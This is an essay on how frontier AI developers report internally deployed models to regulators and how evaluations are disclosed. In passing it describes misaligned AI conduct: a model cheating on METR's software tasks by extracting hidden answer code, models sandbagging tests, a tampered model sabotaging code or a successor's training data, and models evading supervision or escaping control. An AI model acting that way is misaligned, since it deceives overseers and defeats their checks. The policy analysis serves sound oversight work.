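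## AI models used only inside the lab and what regulators are told

Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in cryptography while testing unreleased models. Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. A capability advantage is probably easiest to hide when only the developer's staff use the model, because there are no customers to complain about it and outside researchers and competitors cannot study it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators therefore learn about such a model only if the company tells them.

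The internal version of a model can also be more dangerous than the one on sale. Companies often let researchers use versions that comply with any request, because refusals interrupt their work and employees are easier to trust than strangers. They may also let a model read private code, edit experimental software or start training runs. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a model that had acquired harmful aims, or that an attacker had tampered with, could use this access to hide weaknesses in the company's code or corrupt its successor's training data.

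Most obligations on AI companies begin when they release a model, but regulators in some other industries step in before a product reaches the market. American nuclear power stations have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their plans before they test a drug on people.

### How long models stay out of sight

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published the kind of figures AI companies rarely share. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charted the company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on the charts, three of the points were unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model,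 on a measure of overall ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar chart with one unreleased model on 22 November.

Outsiders therefore learned of Anthropic's August model at least three months late. The charts don't show when staff began using any of these models, how many people had access or what work the models did.

Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that staff had "widely used" Claude Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development, before its announcement in April. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model for harmful behaviour before giving it to staff widely. It also reported that the model made staff four times as productive on average. Productivity gains don't translate directly into faster research, but a company that only doubled its research speed would gain three extra months of progress for every three months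 it kept such a model to itself.

### What California, New York and the European Union require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first American state law to require reports on internal use. New York followed with its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a late amendment gave it the same thresholds as California's law. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

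| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same, if they develop, offer or run the model at least partly in New York | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they report about internal use | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it | The same | How they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or test other models |
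| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| When | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts | Before putting the model on the market, with later updates |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
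| What they may redact | In published documents, anything necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Sensitive details in published summaries; from the AI Office, only what national security law requires |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

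Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in a particular way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

The internal-use summaries are confidential, and both states exempt them from their public records laws. California accepts them through a private channel, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Neither law requires companies to hand over the underlying test results or let anyone check them. The permission to redact covers only published documents, but a company has little need to redact a summary when it decides what goes in. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic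 risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A state could fairly easily punish a company for an outright lie under this rule, but would find it much harder to punish one for leaving out a worrying test.

Companies must also publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including how they review a model before using it "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper object that neither state defines "extensively". Ten engineers might try a model in January and the whole company might depend on it by March, with no clear day when its use became extensive. A model can also change a lot within three months as staff train it further and connect it to new tools. Anthropic's charts show three internal models between August and November, so a quarterly summary could well describe a model that staff had already replaced.

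The rules on reporting incidents have a larger gap. In California and New York, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. If a foreign spy copied an unreleased model and kept quiet, the lab would probably not have to report it. OpenAI would probably not have to report its model's entry into an Australian government service either, unless the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that companies in Europe must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Kwon and Casper note that this applies even if the company never releases the model.

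Europe is weaker on routine reporting. A company submits a detailed report before it puts a model on the market and updates the report as the risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If the company never sells the model, the AI Office may see only a general description of its safety procedures. The AI Act's preamble suggests that building a model into a system for the company's own use counts as putting it on the market, in which case most internal models would need a report. Nobody has tested this reading in court.

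Regulators also have to know which companies to ask. New York requires large developers to register every two years and will publish a list of them, but the list won't include the models they use internally. California has no register. A bill in the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Energy Department demand code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know that the bill covers a company. The bill's main sanction applies only when a developer releases its system to others.

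The American fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that must send summaries, which has $500 million in revenue. In Europe, a company with $10 billion in revenue could face a $300 million fine, or 3 per cent. The AI Office could begin enforcing its rules for new models in 2026 and can do so for older ones in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

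### Capable models below the threshold

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations leaves out many models that lawmakers presumably had in mind. Kaplan said in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that outsiders generally overestimated how much computing the company used. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on McCandlish's comments, mentions an incident that escaped regulation under this threshold and involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

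SB 53 counts the computing used in every stage of training. If a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's first stage and 5 × 10²⁵ for the rest, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's figures also include the later stages, so the models were below the law's threshold. SB 53 doesn't clearly count the computing used to generate training data with a larger model, so a small model could learn a great deal from such data and still be exempt.

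Anthropic is probably not exempt. In the same forum discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for the largest models, perhaps including Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A single such model makes its developer a frontier developer under the law. But the company has to report on internal use only for models above the threshold, so it might report on one model and not on a slightly smaller one that is nearly as capable.

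Anthropic called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering it to 10²⁵. It expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors', because it thinks it trains more efficiently. The lower threshold would also go out of date in about two years if better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, since a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would then take about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

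Companies usually keep these figures secret from competitors, and that secrecy also kept lawmakers from seeing how much the law would miss. McCandlish accepted that publishing them helped competitors, but thought the issue had become too important to keep them secret. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can check whom the law covers. A developer can easily count its own operations, but outsiders can't do so reliably without access to its computers.

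The alternatives have problems too. Pachocki proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan replied that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become much more useful without its loss changing. Kwon and Casper suggest regulating models by what they do, such as work that the company depends on or that gives them access to sensitive systems. This is more closely tied to the danger, but the regulator would have to rely on the company's description of the work. The total computing used to run a model would be easier to measure, but a model that does a lot of harmless work could exceed a limit that a more dangerous model stays under.

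### What developers could report

Charnock and colleagues propose fifteen disclosures about internal models, covering their capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They include models that are also on sale if the company uses them for important internal work, such as AI research or writing training data. If a company couldn't answer everything, they would give priority to four questions:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company look for, and what would it do if it found them?
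2. How do its internal models' abilities differ, broadly, from those of its public models?
3. What safeguards does it use for internal models?
4. What share of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The fourth seems particularly useful. If experts reviewed 90 per cent of changes in one quarter and 40 per cent in the next, a regulator would learn that people were losing track of how the company built its models, without learning how it trained them.

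Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details, but the public would get only a short version because publishing some figures might do harm. For example, if a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its competitors might do the same to avoid falling behind.

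Kwon and Casper set out several ways to strengthen the present schemes rather than recommending a single one. Companies could give regulators their test data and methods as well as a summary, and keep records of every change to an internal model. They could be required to reassess a model when it gained certain abilities or took on new kinds of work. Fines could increase with company size, and executives who knowingly misdescribed an internal model could be personally liable.

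Any report is reliable only if the company is honest. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks, but think it has little incentive to, because its published framework creates a record that others could use against it later. This is probably too optimistic, since hardly anyone outside the company can compare that record with the models. They also describe a better check, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit evaluator, examine their most capable internal models for a joint report. But the companies took part voluntarily, and what outside evaluators can publish depends on their agreement with each developer.

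Anthropic has started publishing some measurements voluntarily. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also announced a plan to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have. These commitments are useful, but a company can stop publishing a voluntary measurement just when the number becomes embarrassing.

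### Review in Washington

The federal government has more influence over unreleased models than either state, but less of its system is public. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It might reasonably have doubted that it could refuse, having just seen Anthropic lose two products for nearly three weeks. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

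In August, lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach while the White House and AI companies worked out safety measures in private (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The administration completed its testing framework that month but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In early November, it was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The NSA has a leading role in the testing, but its deputy director would not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

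In December Axios reported that this review had gone further than the public knew. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models and sometimes slows them down, and the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". Axios doesn't name the models, and it is unclear whether they include the two that Anthropic had to withdraw in June. VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of it, partly because no other federal agency has the skills to test the best models. He could not explain why officials keep it hidden.

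Blocking a model's release doesn't necessarily stop its developer from using it. If officials secretly block a release and do nothing else, the company keeps a capability that its competitors and customers can't have, and the public doesn't know the model exists. The review would protect people from misuse by customers, but might not reduce the risks of internal use. Giving officials access to models before release also does little about a model the company never intends to release, which may be one reason the NSA wants to see all models.

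### Secret reports and secret rules

There are good reasons to keep reports on internal models confidential. A public list of the models' abilities would show spies which company to steal from, and Kwon and Casper worry that competition already discourages companies from spending enough on security. Details of how a company uses its models could also reveal trade secrets, such as a large training run months before the resulting product appears.

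Confidentiality can also make companies more candid. Suppose one developer tests its safeguards in twenty ways and finds three failures, while another runs two tests and finds none. If both must publish the results, the more careful company looks worse. Charnock and colleagues recognise that this pressure could discourage developers from examining themselves closely. A regulator who sees both sets of tests in private can tell which company tested more thoroughly.

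But nobody can hold a regulator to account for decisions they don't know about. Officials might delay a model from a company that had criticised the president, or approve a risky model because their own agency wanted to use it. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out. A company treated unfairly might keep quiet for fear of something worse. Officials who approved a model that later did serious harm could hide their mistake, much as sealing the army's Pearl Harbor report hid its criticism of Washington until after the war.

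The case for confidential reports doesn't justify secret rules. California and New York keep what companies tell them confidential, but anyone can read the laws, and legislators debated them in public, so both states do fairly well by the standard of second-order publicity. The federal framework does badly because its rules are secret too. Officials could publish those rules without revealing what any model can do, how a company trained it or which tests it failed. They might have to withhold the test questions to keep developers from training models to pass, but they could still publish who may block a model, on what grounds and how a company can appeal.

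Officials could also publish how many models they had examined, delayed and rejected. Because there are so few leading developers, a figure published soon after a decision might identify the company. If officials announced one rejection in October, when everyone had expected a new model from OpenAI, people would infer that OpenAI's model had been rejected. An annual report published some months later would reveal much less. California must publish combined figures on safety incidents from 2027 and New York from 2028, but neither has to publish anything about the internal-use summaries. California's law doesn't expressly let its emergency office share those summaries with other agencies, whereas New York's does.

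Independent reviewers could check the companies without publishing their secrets. Under Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act*, a federal bill, licensed organisations would assess how the largest developers manage catastrophic risk. If such reviewers could also compare the government's decisions with its published rules, they would provide a check on officials that a company's own evaluators can't provide.

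### Employees who report problems

Regulators who receive only summaries may need employees to tell them what a company left out. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. This part of the law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to a newspaper.

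Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company, and give those who do monthly updates on its response. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except that anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report doesn't see that one. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report probably contributed to the retaliation, the company, which holds most of the evidence about its own motives, must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

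The whistleblower protection covers any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, including those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. An employee could report a serious danger from a model that the company didn't have to include in its quarterly summary. But the protection applies only to employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who uses an internal model every day but doesn't do that work might be the first to notice it evading supervision, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

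New York's act has no whistleblower protection. Kwon and Casper point out that even where the law protects employees, they have to recognise a problem, understand that it matters legally and accept a risk to their careers. This is hard for someone who may have only part of the evidence and whose friends work on the model.

Employees could also act as a check on federal reviewers, but the law helps them less in that role. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and it doesn't count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk. If the government classified a company's work, as it might under the NSA's proposed rules for cryptography, an employee could commit a crime by describing it to a state official who lacked clearance. Staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies have had a separate legal route to Congress since 1998, through their inspectors general,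 but many AI researchers are neither. SB 53 would probably protect a researcher who reported a dangerous model that federal officials had approved, but not one who complained that officials had blocked a safe model for political reasons.

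## Secret tests and unpublished evaluation results

AI companies' reports to regulators rely on evaluations that outsiders can rarely examine in full. A company or tester can withhold the questions, the results, or the terms on which an outside evaluator worked. Keeping the questions secret can make a score more trustworthy, because nobody can prepare for them. But when the results or terms are secret, the score is usually less trustworthy, because readers can't tell whether the company published only its flattering scores or could have blocked a critical report.

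### Why testers hide the questions

In a held-out test, the testers keep the questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can solve 40 per cent of them without having seen the answers. If 30 of the answers were in its training data and it has memorised them, it will get those 30 right and about 28 of the other 70, for a score of about 58. This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train models on text from the internet, where people copy and discuss published tests.

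Practice on similar questions also raises scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares AI models. As the share of this data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model improved little on other tasks. Keeping test questions secret therefore only partly prevents inflated scores if developers know what kind of question to expect.

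Tests of dangerous capabilities may also need secrecy because publishing them could help an attacker. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester might ask it why a particular laboratory procedure keeps failing. The answer key would be a troubleshooting guide for that procedure. Even detailed scores could be dangerous, since they might show an attacker which steps the model is good at, though a single overall score reveals much less.

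### FrontierMath and its sponsor

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 core problems and had access to nearly all the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the questions and answers. OpenAI could therefore study the problems while its competitors could not.

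The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before its December announcement of o3, a model that set a record on the test. Epoch AI then named its sponsor, but waited until January 2025 to explain who owned the problems and who could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know that an AI company was paying for their work, although the contract had allowed Epoch AI to tell them that.

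In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. He added that AI companies benefit from uncontaminated tests. This is a fair point, since a company that trains on a test can no longer use it to tell whether its next model is better. But a record score is also good publicity, and outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a verbal promise. Even a developer that kept the promise could gain an advantage by using the problems to choose between versions of a model.

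Epoch AI's remedy was a held-out set of 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so Epoch AI could test models on problems whose answers no developer had. The Decoder quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had run this test.

If a model solved 40 per cent of the other problems and only 10 per cent of the held-out ones, its developer had probably used the solutions. A smaller gap would be weak evidence, because a model that solves a quarter of such problems on average will score below 20 or above 30 per cent on a set of 50 about a third of the time by luck. OpenAI could also have hired mathematicians to solve the held-out problems, although this would have been expensive and hard to excuse.

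Epoch AI had to keep FrontierMath's problems secret for the test to work, but hiding OpenAI's sponsorship did nothing to protect the test. Some contributors might have refused to help if they had known about the sponsorship, and readers who saw o3's record score in December 2024 could not tell that OpenAI had the answers to most of the questions.

### The best of 27 models

A company can also improve its score by taking a test many times and publishing only the best result. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site calculates each model's rating from these votes. Developers can enter unreleased models under code names.

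Singh and colleagues used records of two million contests covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected contests from the live site in early 2025. They found 27 from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from universities. A separate ranking for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta. The site published ratings only for publicly available models, so Meta could compare all its variants privately before choosing which to release.

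Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good and their ratings differ only by luck. The standard deviation measures the typical size of these errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, any one rating has a 2.5 per cent chance of being at least 1.96 standard deviations too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 is that far off is 1 − 0.975²⁷, so about half the time the highest-rated variant will seem at least 1.96 standard deviations better than it is. On average, the highest rating is almost exactly two standard deviations too high. This average rises fastest with the first few extra variants, from 0.56 for two variants to 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

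Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above the model's true rating. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

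LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the ratings of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It also objected that a simulation in the paper, which suggested gains of 100 points or more, used an arbitrary amount of noise. This criticism seems right. The paper also describes the simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink as new votes came in.

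New votes correct the error. A model rated 20 points too high after 3,000 votes will, on average, be 10 points too high after 6,000 and 2 points too high after 30,000. But companies advertise their ratings when they launch a model, before most of those votes arrive. For developers that had tested more than ten models at once, LMArena promised to mark a model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

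LMArena also said that testing many variants benefits everyone by helping developers find their best model. This is true if the variants really differ, though the winner's rating will still include some luck. The two sides also disagreed about fairness. The paper's authors, most of whom worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the site, thought only a few favoured developers knew they could enter many variants. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. It also promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.

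Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that LMArena's first public reply ignored the unpublished scores. Those scores would show how often a company's models disappoint, which might be more informative than its best result. The site has fixed only part of the problem. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, ratings from before a release are preliminary until enough new votes arrive, but developers may still test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to about three variants at a time. Listing just the number of variants beside each rating would also help, and would reveal very little about unreleased products.

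### What companies publish about dangerous capabilities

A company may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities. If it tested 27 equally capable versions of a model and published only the weakest result, it would understate the danger by about two standard deviations. Developers describe these tests in system cards, which they publish alongside new models, and some also publish separate risk reports.

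Companies can safely publish more about cyber tests than about biological ones. Anthropic published Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on known Firefox flaws, which are much less dangerous once repaired. Instructions for growing a pathogen stay dangerous, so a developer may never be able to publish the questions from some biological tests. It can still say how many tests it ran, who designed them and what score would have caused concern.

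Companies also differ in how much they disclose. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of OpenAI's system card for that model, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's cards contain many things that OpenAI's leave out. Anthropic has also published facts that reflect badly on it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such disclosure in a risk report. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models after incidents during cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

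Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information: it might help malicious people, or it might be commercially sensitive, as details of computing or training can be. Secrecy protects the public in the first case but mainly protects the company in the second. Anthropic could argue that commercial secrecy also slows a dangerous race between developers, but that argument would justify hiding almost anything a competitor would like to know.

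Even when a company publishes a result, its choice of words can mislead. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement may well have been true, but it sounded more certain and reassuring than the evidence warranted.

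A score can also depend heavily on decisions that most readers never see. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks (METR, 2026). METR usually measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. A company could have published only the lowest to make its model look safe, or only the highest to impress customers.

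More generally, a model can be made to underperform on tests, so low scores alone are weak evidence of safety and cannot prove that it lacks a capability.

### Who controls the evaluator's report

Outside evaluators can see some information that the public can't, but the company usually sets the terms. The table compares four arrangements. It draws on METR's account of its GPT-5.6 evaluation, Anthropic's October announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and OpenAI (2025), which reported tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models.

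| Arrangement | What the evaluator could see | What the company could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other, summer 2025 | The other company's models, with some safeguards off | Each tester published its own findings |
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without safeguards, the models' reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | Review it and block conclusions based on private information |
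| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools, with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Redact certain kinds of information, but not veto the findings |
| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Material within a scope agreed with each group | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding in June that OpenAI would review METR's report only for confidential information. METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI had a legal right to block some of those conclusions, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The warning was useful because readers who saw only a favourable report could not otherwise have known that OpenAI might have blocked an unfavourable one.

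Anthropic has given up its veto, but it can still remove the evidence behind a finding. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic and METR use predefined categories of sensitive information, and that Anthropic decides what falls within them. Within weeks, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely gave its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

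METR was allowed to say that this had happened, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust. A year earlier, METR (2025) had found that the redactions in another Anthropic report were justified on balance and accurately marked. The redactions seem to have become a bigger problem as the reports began to cover how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, where the best evidence is also what competitors most want to see.

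METR does use its freedom to disagree. In May, METR (2026) published its view that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

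OpenAI's four agreements are narrower. Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's promise.

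Apollo Research insisted on being free to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, and it soon did so. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps so much that Apollo could not determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. If Apollo had been barred from disclosing this, a later report that it had found nothing might have seemed reassuring.

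Access during training matters because some dangers appear long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the incident involving Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic had the same limitation, but each company used its own internal tests, which the other presumably could not have trained for. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single team can think of every useful test. The results did not simply favour the tester. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures, while several other OpenAI models did worse than comparable Claude models. But competitors have reasons not to show each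 other unreleased models or training methods, so they can hardly replace independent evaluators.

The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's public criticism of Anthropic suggests that these ties haven't silenced it, but an evaluator that depends on a company's permission has a reason to avoid losing that permission.

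### Ways to reveal more

Giving a regulator or evaluator the full results in private would reduce several of these problems. Someone who could see all 27 variants would not be misled by the best one, and an expert in biology could judge whether a secret test was any good. But the recipient would have to protect the information, because spies could steal it from them as well as from the company. The public would also have to rely on the recipient, so private reports work better if the recipient can publish a conclusion without the company's approval.

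Public summaries would be more useful if evaluators wrote them. A company has an incentive to describe 1.97 as "not yet" two, while an evaluator can say "roughly two" without revealing how anyone measured it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint report on four developers' internal models, is one example. METR gave each company a private report before publishing the joint one. It stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. This statement was an important safeguard because the companies had to approve what METR disclosed. A good summary would also give the number of tests and model versions, including those with unpublished results.

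Delayed publication suits secrets that become less sensitive over time. A training method that would help competitors today may be common knowledge in two years, so a company could put an expiry date on each commercial redaction. Unless the answers would still help someone make a weapon, a tester can publish its questions once it stops using them, which would let outsiders check whether they were fair.

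Delay also makes a warning less useful. METR's finding that Anthropic's July models might have crossed an early-warning threshold came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the risk report covered. By then Anthropic had developed stronger internal models. Evaluators should therefore be able to publish a short conclusion at once, even if they have to publish the evidence later.

A company could make selective reporting harder by publishing a hash of its plans before testing begins, as Anthropic did with software flaws it was keeping secret. The plans would list the tests, the number of model versions and the scores that would cause concern. When the company later published the plans, anyone could see whether it had dropped a test or moved a threshold. A company could still plan weak tests, so an evaluator should read the plans first.

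Anthropic decides for itself what counts as sensitive, so it judges evidence about its own conduct. An independent expert with access to the full report could instead settle disputes about redactions by deciding whether a passage would help attackers or competitors, and whether readers need it to judge the risk. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
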